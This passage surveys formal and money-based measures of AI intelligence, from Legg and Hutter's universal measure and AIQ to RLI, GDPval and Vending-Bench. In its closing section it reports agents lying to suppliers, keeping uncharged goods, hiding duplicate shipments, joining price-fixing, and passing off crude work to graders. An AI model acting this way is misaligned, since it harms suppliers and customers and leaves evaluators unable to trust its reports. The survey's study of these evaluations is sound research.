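The sum covers every state of the environment that the agent can tell apart, and every internal state and time that it predicts. L is the length of the predictions and K is their length after compression, so repetitive predictions count for less. Gamez combines environments by adding their scores and then reducing the total if the environments are similar, so two nearly identical mazes count for about as much as one. He calls the result crystallised intelligence. He defines fluid intelligence as its rate of change, so an agent with nothing left to learn has none, however fast it learned before.

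He tried the measure on a simple simulated agent in several mazes made of walls, empty squares and squares with rewards. The agent senses the square it is on and the squares ahead, to the left and to the right. It can turn either way or try to jump forward, which fails if there is a wall. It predicts its next readings from what happened before in the same situation. If the situation is new, it treats every reading as equally likely.

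The system first switched learning off and had the agent try every movement in every location, to record the true probabilities. Then it switched learning on and compared the agent's predictions with that record as the agent explored. It fitted a smooth curve to the crystallised score and took the slope as fluid intelligence.

The system calculated both quantities in real time and tracked them as the agent learned, which shows that the measure can be calculated on a small scale. This doesn't establish whether a higher value means more intelligence. Finding out would require comparing agents or comparing the measure with some other test. The agent also gets no credit for collecting the rewards in the mazes, which count only as one more thing to predict.

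Gamez's measure favours good observers. It would give a high score to a forecaster who predicts share prices perfectly but earns $0 because they never trade. Legg and Hutter say of another passive test that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Chen addresses this by defining intelligence as the ability to predict combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions, but someone then has to say what counts as a benefit.

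Gamez also points out that an agent could fill its memory with counters that go up by one at every step, and predict them perfectly in any environment. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the outside world. Without some such correction, the agent could raise its score by creating easy things to predict, much as it could by choosing easy goals.

### The "reward is enough" dispute

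This assumes that some choice of reward could work. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, go much further and suggest that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing. It discovered new opening sequences in Go, and the same method mastered chess.

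Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects may need to understand tides, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. If they are right, either dollars or pebbles would work as a reward. They also argue that one reward in one sufficiently complex environment could be enough for general intelligence, which would make Legg and Hutter's endless list of environments unnecessary.

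Bacteria are a difficult case for measuring intelligence by reward. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as a reward signal that drove the emergence of natural intelligence, yet bacteria collect a great deal of it without language or plans. Even if bacteria fall far short of the maximum reward, a score has to rank agents below that maximum, and the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that the one with more reward is more intelligent.

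Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan, calls the hypothesis a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to profit, and traces it to the economists' model of people as maximisers of wealth. He objects that crime persists even though the typical criminal could earn more by other means. This is decent evidence that people don't maximise income, but it doesn't settle whether maximising income would take intelligence. He also cites simulated markets in which traders with almost no intelligence produce realistic behaviour, which he attributes to the rules of the market. This is a reason not to read too much into a trader's profits, though it doesn't show that such traders earn as much as clever ones.

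Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. Glukhov replies that it could do so by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family, unless a person adds constraints. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) mentions a milder case, a cleaning robot that hides the mess. Both robots could be intelligent despite having bad goals.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that a single number is enough as a reward. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Reading reward as dollars is an extreme case, because prices fix all the weights. Glukhov gives the example of a social network's algorithm that must balance revenue against the quality of what it shows. If its reward is in dollars, quality counts only as far as it brings in revenue.

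Other researchers take positions in between. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the hypothesis but holds that human-like behaviour also requires a minimal set of components, which an agent could have from the start or learn. Reward is evidently not the only route to capable systems. Wyeth and Hutter observe that leading AI systems are now trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning is still important.

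Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, doubts that prediction or reward will describe minds far beyond the human level. He speculates that pursuing reward may be a habit of early minds that live with material scarcity. If so, money would be an especially short-lived measure of intelligence, since things have prices only because they are scarce.

For present-day agents, Silver and colleagues' argument depends more on a rich environment than on the reward. Collecting pebbles takes many abilities because the world contains tides, tools and other people. Typing forms into a database for a dollar each takes very few, however many forms there are.

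## Choosing which environments count as practical

If the environment matters more than the reward, a tester has to decide which environments to include and how much each one counts. Replacing the weight 2^(−K(μ)) in Υ with any number w_μ that isn't negative gives a general formula:

Υ_w(π) = Σ w_μ V(π, μ)

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls any score of this form a weighted intelligence measure. A tester restricts the sum to practical environments by setting w_μ to zero for all the others, and can then rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1.

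After deleting the impractical environments, the tester also needs new weights for the jobs that remain. Suppose a data-entry job takes 1,000 bits to describe and a bookkeeping job takes 1,020. If the tester keeps the factor 2^(−K), data entry counts about a million times as much as bookkeeping. No ordinary difference in pay would make up for that, so the score would depend almost entirely on data entry.

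The weights determine which agent scores highest. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that this agent uses the weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in and maximises expected reward. With the weights 2^(−K), that agent is AIXI. If all the weight is on one payroll job, the agent's initial beliefs already specify that job and its rules.

A test's breadth depends on the variety of its tasks, which can't be measured by counting environments. Alexander and colleagues prove that if the weights w_μ add up to 1, and the expected running total of reward in each environment stays between −1 and 1, then an agent's overall score equals its value in one combined environment. This environment behaves as if one of the originals had been picked at random at the start, with probability w_μ, and the agent didn't know which. A test of 100 equally weighted jobs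 is therefore equivalent to one environment in which an agency assigns the agent one of those jobs at random.

### Giving one job half the weight

A tester can favour a single environment without changing Legg and Hutter's formula, by choosing the reference machine. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proves that for any environment, some reference machine gives it a weight of one half and gives all the others combined almost none.

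Suppose the chosen environment is a payroll job, and the tester wants all other environments together to add less than one millionth to any score. Hibbard's construction then gives a machine that treats programs as follows:

- The program "1" runs the payroll job.
- A program that starts with between 1 and 20 zeros, followed by a 1, never halts.
- A program that starts with 21 zeros runs whatever comes next on an ordinary reference machine.

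The shortest program for the payroll job is now one bit long, so the job's weight is 2^(−1), or 1/2. Any other environment needs 21 zeros in front of its ordinary program, which multiplies its ordinary weight by 2^(−21). Since the ordinary weights add up to at most 1, the new ones add up to at most 2^(−21), or about half a millionth. If V is an agent's value in the payroll job, its score satisfies:

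V/2 ≤ Υ < V/2 + 0.000001

The tester can make the last term as small as they like by adding more zeros. An agent that earns 80% of the available pay scores 0.4, while one that can do everything except payroll scores less than a millionth.

The proof works for any environment in E, which can include a paid job. The payroll job qualifies because a simulation of it is computable and the halving formula keeps its total reward within the cap. The machine is still universal, because it can run any program using 21 extra bits. A test of one paid job is therefore a special case of Υ, apart from the factor of 1/2 and a negligible error. But the same proof would also justify a test of guessing zeros, so it supports the dollar reading less than it seems to.

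Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine. A strict enough limit would rule out the payroll machine, because it has to contain a full description of the job. But someone still has to choose the limit, and many machines within it will weight environments differently.

Not even AIXI is safe from an awkward choice of machine. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n rounds. It pays AIXI nothing in those rounds and pays some other agent the maximum. If those rounds carry most of the reward and the tester gives this environment half the weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI. (AIXI here uses a different reference machine from the test.)

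Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". They also show that no agent matches or beats another in every computable environment and beats it in at least one. Any ranking of agents therefore needs weights on the environments, and choosing practical weights is no more arbitrary in principle than choosing a reference machine.

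### Equal weights and No Free Lunch

Weighting every environment equally seems like the neutral choice, and it is possible if the number of environments is finite. Hibbard considers this case partly because the universe may be finite, citing physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that it contains no more than 10⁹⁰ bits of information.

In Hibbard's finite model, an environment is a table that gives the next state, an observation and a reward for each state and action. He assumes that an environment never returns to an earlier state, and he gives equal weight to all tables with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

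Suppose each round pays either $0 or $1. For every table in which an agent's next action pays $1, there is another that is identical except that this action, in this state, pays $0. The agent has never been in this state before, so it has behaved identically in both tables up to this point, and its average pay for this round across the two is 50 cents. The same pairing works for every round and every agent, so a brilliant agent and one that tosses coins both average 50 cents a round.

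This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, which holds that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. The assumption about states is less artificial than it looks. Hibbard argues that the second law of thermodynamics prevents the physical universe from repeating a state exactly. But the equal weighting is unrealistic. Most of the tables have no pattern, so an agent cannot predict its future rewards from its past ones, whereas in a real payroll job next month usually resembles this month.

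A useful measure must therefore favour environments in which agents can learn from experience. Kolmogorov complexity does this, but it also allows the payroll machine. To fix this, Hibbard writes the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and sets a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few very short programs from dominating the score. Numbers help because an agent can recognise that 20.1 degrees is close to 20.2, as people do when they predict the physical world.

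Hibbard also questions whether simple environments deserve the most weight. Short programs are better as answers, but Υ uses programs as questions, and longer ones are arguably harder. With finitely many environments, the tester can give complex environments more weight than simple ones and allow the agent more time to learn them. This is a good argument for a finite list, but random numerical programs are still very different from practical work such as bookkeeping.

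### Weights that reflect the actual world

Legg and Hutter suggest in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* replacing K(μ) with K(μ|D) to reflect knowledge of the world. D is a body of background knowledge such as Wikipedia, and K(μ|D) is the length of the shortest program for μ that can consult D, not counting D itself. A bookkeeping job might take a million bits to describe from scratch, because the description must include the tax rules. If D already contains those rules, perhaps 5,000 bits are enough.

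The job's weight then rises enormously, but simple games keep their weight because background knowledge never makes a description much longer. A 20-bit Two Coins Game still outweighs the 5,000-bit job by a factor with about 1,500 digits. Conditional complexity makes a test practical only if D shortens the descriptions of jobs to about the length of the simplest games, or if the tester also excludes the games.

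D could be a catalogue of jobs. If it lists 1,024 jobs in full, a program can pick one with a 10-bit number and a short instruction to look it up, so each job gets about the same weight. But the tester has then chosen the weights by choosing the catalogue, much as Hibbard's tester chose them by building a machine.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes this choice explicit. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, argues that people and practical AI systems combine some universality with some specialisation to particular environments and goals. His "pragmatic general intelligence" therefore has separate weights for each. In the notation of *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. An agent's score is its expected performance:

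Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g), summed over environments and goals

Here V measures how well the agent achieves goal g, over whatever period suits that goal. The same restaurant can be paired with several goals, such as cooking dinner, cleaning the floor and making a profit. The dollar reading puts all of γ's weight on profit.

The definition leaves ν open, and a tester who measures reward in dollars has to choose it carefully. Suppose customers order 100 tasks at $10 each and one task at $1,000, spending $1,000 on each kind. If ν is proportional to the number of tasks, both kinds contribute equally to the score of an agent that can do everything. If ν is proportional to spending, the $1,000 task contributes 100 times as much as all the $10 tasks combined, because its price counts once in the weight and again in the reward.

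Goertzel also defines an efficient version, which divides performance by the computation an agent uses. A net dollar score already accounts for computation by subtracting its cost, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose computation costs $10 a unit. Agent A earns $100 with one unit, and agent B earns $1,000 with 20 units. Agent A earns more per unit ($100 against $50), but agent B makes more profit ($800 against $90).

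The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests starting with weights based on program length and updating them on data from our universe. The update multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of the data under that environment. Suppose environment A's program is 10 bits long and environment B's is 14, so A starts with 16 times B's weight. Eight observations then arrive, each certain under B but 50% likely under A. A's weight falls by a factor of 256 relative to B's, so B ends up with 16 times A's weight.

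A commenter replies that the agent is supposed to do this by itself. The objection is fair if the score should measure learning, because a test that starts from updated weights favours agents that already know what the update would have taught them. It is much weaker if every agent can study the same data before the test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* similarly mentions letting agents train on sample environments first, in which case very powerful agents such as AIXI should do well on any reference machine. But giving every agent access to Wikipedia wouldn't give them equal knowledge, because a language model may have read it and much else during training.

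None of this guarantees that an environment contains other agents, but paid work depends on customers, colleagues and competitors. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) point out that weights based on program length give environments with other agents almost zero probability on most reference machines. They propose weights derived from a simplified kind of evolution and name them after Darwin and Wallace.

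Several agents with identical bodies share an environment. At each step, an agent whose average reward so far is R dies with probability:

δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the worst possible average, −1, has an 11% chance of dying, while one with the best, +1, has a 1% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. The environment also changes at random from time to time, so agents can't survive just by memorising it. After many steps, an examinee will probably face capable rivals.

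Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admit that nobody can compute these weights in practice. They suggest building the test in stages, using agents that pass one level as the competition at the next. They reject the simpler option of copying environments from human life, because the test would then depend on human beings and would be useless for measuring agents far more intelligent than humans. This is a serious objection to reading reward as dollars in a universal measure, but it matters little to a tester who only wants to know which agent to hire.

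### AIQ, a test made of random programs

Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness instead tried to keep the environments general. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimates Υ by running agents in randomly generated programs.

The test generates each program bit by bit until the program ends. A particular program of length ℓ therefore turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs are automatically more common and nobody has to calculate K. The estimate is a plain average over N sampled programs:

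AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

V̂ is the reward the agent collects in one trial of program pᵢ. Legg and Veness don't discount rewards, because discounting gives the least weight to the later rounds, when an agent has learned the most. They instead use trials of fixed length, with rewards scaled to between −100 and +100.

The reference machine is based on BF, a language with eight symbols that move a pointer along a tape, change the numbers on it, read, write and loop. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so environments can be unpredictable. They discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps in a round, and those that never read or never write. One extra bit determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected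 score of zero.

They tested six kinds of agent, with 10,000 sampled programs per test for all but MC-AIXI, which needs much more computation:

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Rank in trials of 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures | 1 |
| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate | 2 |
| Q(λ) | Like Q(0), but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward | 3 |
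| Q(0) | Learns how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation | 4 |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations | 5 |
| Random | Acts at random | 6, with a score of 0 |

Legg and Veness expected this order. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter trials, but only MC-AIXI changed rank, because it learns slowly. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score, while a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

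The order also stayed the same under small changes to the machine, such as different numbers of tape symbols. This is evidence against the worry that the choice of machine decides everything, but only mild evidence, because Legg and Veness tried just one basic machine. They find it encouraging that this was the first one they tried.

Vadinský repeated the experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). Freq and the three Q-learning agents performed much as before, but MC-AIXI's results differed. Changing the number of available actions had some effect, contrary to the original findings. He judges the test reliable overall, though sensitive to its settings and perhaps not complex enough. In his review *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), he still rates AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence available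 at the time.

A newer version of the software adds two agents, VPG and PPO, that use deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. Vadinský and Zeman (2024) compared them with classical Q-learning in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*. All three reached a similar maximum AIQ given enough training, but they differed widely with little training, and PPO learned faster than VPG. AIQ can therefore show differences in learning speed that would not appear in a test of fully trained agents.

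### Breadth against relevance

AIQ is a poor guide to whether an agent could do a job. Almost 40% of the eligible programs were at most ten symbols long, and none was designed to contain customers, invoices or English. Legg and Veness also mention a related test, with environments of three to nine states, in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning agent, although those people could presumably do many jobs that the agent could not.

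Ideally, Legg and Veness would use a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge is as likely in the test as in life. They suggest three-dimensional space and elementary physics as an intermediate step, but used BF because realistic machines are much harder to build. A fully realistic machine would make AIQ close to a test of practical environments, but it would also bring back the problem of built-in knowledge.

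Suppose a payroll program contains all the tax rules and earns the full pay for payroll, but nothing in any other job. A learning agent starts with no knowledge of any job and, because it needs time to learn, earns 70% of the available pay in each. If payroll has a share w of the total weight, the scores are:

Payroll program: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w  
Learning agent: w × 0.7 + (1 − w) × 0.7 = 0.7

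The payroll program wins whenever payroll has more than 70% of the weight. An employer who needs only payroll should be happy with this result and needn't care whether the program learned the rules or its developer typed them in. But the result is a poor measure of intelligence, because the learning agent could take over any of the other jobs.

With 100 equally weighted jobs, the payroll program's score falls to 0.01. If the tester publishes the list, though, a developer can write 100 such programs, bundle them together and score 1 without any learning. Goertzel proposes a separate measure of an agent's "degree of generality" to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. Reporting it beside the dollar score would show that the payroll program is narrow, but a large enough bundle might still look general.

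Keeping the jobs secret works better. If the tester draws them from 10,000 equally likely possibilities, a bundle that covers 100 of them would score only about 0.01 on average. Secrecy is harder to arrange for language models, because their training text describes most occupations. The tester could invent a new tax code and ask for a payroll that follows it, which would reward learning the rules during the test. But no customer needs a payroll under an invented tax code, so the tester would have to set the price.

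## Tests that score AI systems in money

Real jobs are paid, and AI researchers have long considered using them as a test. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". According to the passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, an AI program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and until then researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs it can do. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists the employment test after two other proposals, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree, and describes it as more demanding than either.

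Nilsson's measure gives each job the same weight, whereas the dollar reading would weight each job by its pay. Suppose an economy consists of 90 clerks who each earn $30,000 and 10 lawyers who each earn $300,000. A machine that can do only the clerks' work can do 90% of the jobs, but those jobs account for about 47% of the wages.

### Work that somebody has already paid for

Since nobody can try a machine in every job, testers take samples. For a benchmark called SWE-Lancer, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, collected over 1,400 programming tasks from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The payouts came to $1 million in total. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), the leading models at first failed most of the tasks. That paper introduces a similar set of over 1,100 tasks, but with estimated prices that average $306. (It gives their total value as roughly $1.6 million,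 which can't be right if the other two figures are, since 1,100 tasks at $306 come to about $340,000.)

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers, who also reported how long each project had taken and what it had cost. The resulting index (RLI) has 240 projects, together worth $143,991, and covers much more than programming, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and accompanying files, but no money to manage. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed 94.4% of the time.

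The main score is the share of projects that the judges accept. Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", which adds up what the accepted projects had cost when a person did them:

| Agent, 2025 | Projects accepted, of 240 | Dollars "earned" |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 |
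| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 |

Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but "earned" $322 less, so their ranking depends on whether successes or dollars are counted. The dollar totals depend on very few projects, though. At least one project in the index cost over $10,000, and an agent that completed only that project would have "earned" more than all six agents combined.

The best score has since risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, or 38 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports this figure for Anthropic's Fable 5, along with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) dates the results to July 2026 and lists Fable 5 at 16.1%. Part of the rise came from bigger budgets and a better harness, the software through which a language model receives observations and acts.

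A project's price is a poor measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Freelancers charge more for projects that take longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate doesn't fall as the human hours increase. The models can't yet transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A score in dollars therefore gives the most weight to the work that takes people longest, which may be easy for an AI system.

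OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) values tasks by wages instead of project prices. The researchers hired experienced professionals from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They estimate a task's value by multiplying the time a professional needs by the occupation's median hourly wage. A seven-hour task, which is about average, would be worth $280 at $40 an hour. This is what an employer would save in wages, which may be very different from what a customer would pay. A report that takes twice as long to write is worth twice as much by this method, even if it is no more useful.

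But GDPval's main score leaves these values out. An expert in the occupation compares unlabelled pieces of work by a model and a professional and says which is better, so the score measures graders' preferences. On the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, when graders rated 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

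At that time GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, matched or beat the professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the same model, at a lower setting, completed 2.5% of RLI's projects. Most of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, while RLI's projects are mostly visual and took people 29 hours on average. Neither percentage measures Nilsson's fraction of jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent gets complete instructions at the start and never has to ask the client a question. They conclude that even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

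### Simulated shops and real ones

The agent never receives any money in these tests, so it can't invest its earnings or go broke. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) instead has language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It can search for suppliers, order by email, set prices and keep notes.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the suppliers' replies. It also gives each product a normal price, a normal sales volume and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to the price. If a soda normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% cuts sales by 30%, so the machine sells 7 cans at $2.40 and takes in $16.80 instead of $20. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weather, the day of the week and the range of products, and adds random noise. The final account determines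 the score, without a judge.

In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. A person who played once, for five hours without preparation, finished with $844. The models were far less consistent. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and couldn't stock the machine. It announced that the business had closed, then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee was still leaving its account.

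These scores are net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price, so a score can include value the agent hasn't earned yet. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage.

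Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, fixed this in a second version, which counts only the bank balance after a simulated year. It also has suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

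The balance includes each agent's starting $500, so an agent that breaks even ends with $500. An agent that does nothing ends with $0, because the daily fee uses up its money in 250 days.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents have vending machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that competition lowered all three models' earnings. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 alone but $10,530 against the other two. Grok 4.7 made about $1,300 more than Opus 5.5 when each ran alone, but $164 less when they competed. That reversal could be luck, since there were only four games, but the drop in earnings is what one would expect if a dollar score depends on who else is in the market.

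The money tests also give conflicting results, so their shared use of dollars doesn't mean they measure the same ability. Fable 5 has the best RLI score, well over twice that of GPT-5.5. But the later Fable 5.1 made only $5,422 in Vending-Bench 2, while GPT-5.5 made $7,524.

Real money has been harder to earn than simulated money. In 2025 Anthropic let a modified version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic then changed the set-up, including the model, for a second phase.

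The Wall Street Journal tried something similar in its own offices with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. The reporters had also manipulated it into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The store in that title belongs to Andon Labs. A visitor in September 2026 found it without customers and losing heavily, while Andon Labs' simulated machines were making five-figure sums that same month.

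Only a few shops were tested, each in a single run, so the results can't be used to rank models. But they are good evidence that simulated income overstates what an agent would earn. Simulated customers may ask for refunds, but they don't spend hours persuading the agent to give away its stock. The simulated machine is also guaranteed buyers as long as its products and prices are reasonable, unlike a new store in San Francisco.

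### Subtracting the cost of the agent

Income is not profit, and running an AI agent can be expensive. Suppose an agent spends m dollars on each project it attempts and completes a share p of them, for an average price of P. Its profit per attempt is:

pP − m

For Fable 5 on RLI, p is 0.158. The average project cost about $600, so pP is about $95 if the completed projects were typical. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, and an agent that spent the full amount every time would lose about $55 per attempt. Fable 5 presumably spent less, because the Center set the limit high enough that most projects wouldn't reach it. But the projects that AI can complete may be cheaper than average. Those that Manus completed in 2025 averaged $287, and at that price Fable 5 would have to spend less than $45 per attempt to make a profit.

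RLI's "dollars earned" doesn't subtract this cost. Mazeika and colleagues do subtract it in another measure, "autoflation", which is the percentage a client saves across all the projects by using the cheapest acceptable option for each. But autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for each of ten projects, and an agent charges $50 per attempt and succeeds at only one. Autoflation is then 7.5%, a saving of $150 on $2,000. A client who can't tell in advance which attempt will succeed pays $500 to try the agent on all ten projects, then $1,800 for freelancers to do the other nine. The total is $2,300, which is 15% more than without any AI.

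Patwardhan and colleagues include failures in their estimates for GDPval. In one scenario, a professional tries the model, checks the result, and does the task personally if no attempt is good enough. With a single attempt, the expected cost is:

m + r + (1 − p)H

Here r is the cost of checking and H is the cost of doing the task by hand. If a seven-hour task is paid at $40 an hour, the model costs $1 to run, checking takes an hour, and 47.6% of results are good enough, the expected cost is about $188. That is a third less than the $280 it would cost without the model. Checking accounts for $40 of the $41 spent on trying the model. The calculation also assumes that the professional catches every bad result, and that employers would use work that graders rate as equal to a professional's.

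For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs publishes what it costs to run some of the models for the simulated year. If the simulated income were real, the profits would be:

| Model | Final balance | Running cost | Profit after cost and the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

The ranking stays the same, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol shrinks from $1,087 to $381. That gap could easily be chance, since Astra's average has a reported uncertainty of $1,074. An owner with many machines would also care how much money each model ties up, and GPT-6 Sol needs an eighth as much for running costs.

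The simulation may already charge the agent for the text it produces. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary on a third-party site, mentions that the agent's instructions include a price of $100 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces). Andon Labs puts a typical run at 60 to 100 million tokens. If the simulation deducts that price, a run costs $6,000 to $10,000 in simulated money, and subtracting the running cost separately would count it twice. A model could then also raise its balance considerably by writing less.

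### Cheating the supplier, the customer and the grader

Vending-Bench 2 gives full credit for money that an agent makes by lying. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. On an order of 100 cans, the lie would save $35 and have the same effect on the bank balance as an honestly negotiated discount of that size.

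Andon Labs found many such cases in September 2026. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods they had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. The older Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games against other agents, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

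An honest agent can evidently still get a high score. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest balance of all, never lied, according to Andon Labs. People found this out only by reading the agents' messages and reasoning, because the final balances don't show whether an agent lied.

In RLI and GDPval, an AI system could gain by deceiving the grader. One RLI project requires a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude shape without textures. Human judges can catch this by opening the 3D file.

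An automated judge is more likely than a human one to accept bad work. The Center for AI Safety built one from a leading AI model and tuned it until it accepted about the same share of earlier models' work overall as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects (43), while human judges had accepted 6.25% (15). A client who relied on it would have paid for at least 28 projects that people rejected. For Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8% instead of 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so a tester could use it to compare agents but not to decide what to pay them.

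Human grading also has limits. RLI's judges took 11.4 minutes on average to assess work that had typically taken a freelancer more than 11 hours, and Mazeika and colleagues expect the judges to agree less often as the AI work gets more complex. A fault that a client would discover a month later doesn't affect the score. In GDPval, graders aren't told which work is the model's, but they can sometimes guess from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

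Some GDPval tasks also let an agent cheat without deceiving anyone. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, but an agent with web access can look up what happened.

### Where manual work drops out

Nilsson, in *The Future of Work*, describes the goal of strong AI as automating every task that people can do, "cognitive as well as physical". An employment test based on that goal would include plumbers and cooks, whom RLI and GDPval leave out.

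Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work, which are mostly digital, and removed any that need physical labour, such as local photography. They also excluded work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. The final index covers 23 categories.

Patwardhan and colleagues looked at wage data for 831 occupations but considered only those that are mainly digital. They had GPT-4o classify each task in an occupation as digital or not, then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital. Even in qualifying occupations, GDPval tests only the work done on a computer. Workers in the 44 occupations they chose earn about $3 trillion a year in total, which is a large part of the economy but still far short of "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans"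 in Nilsson's proposal.

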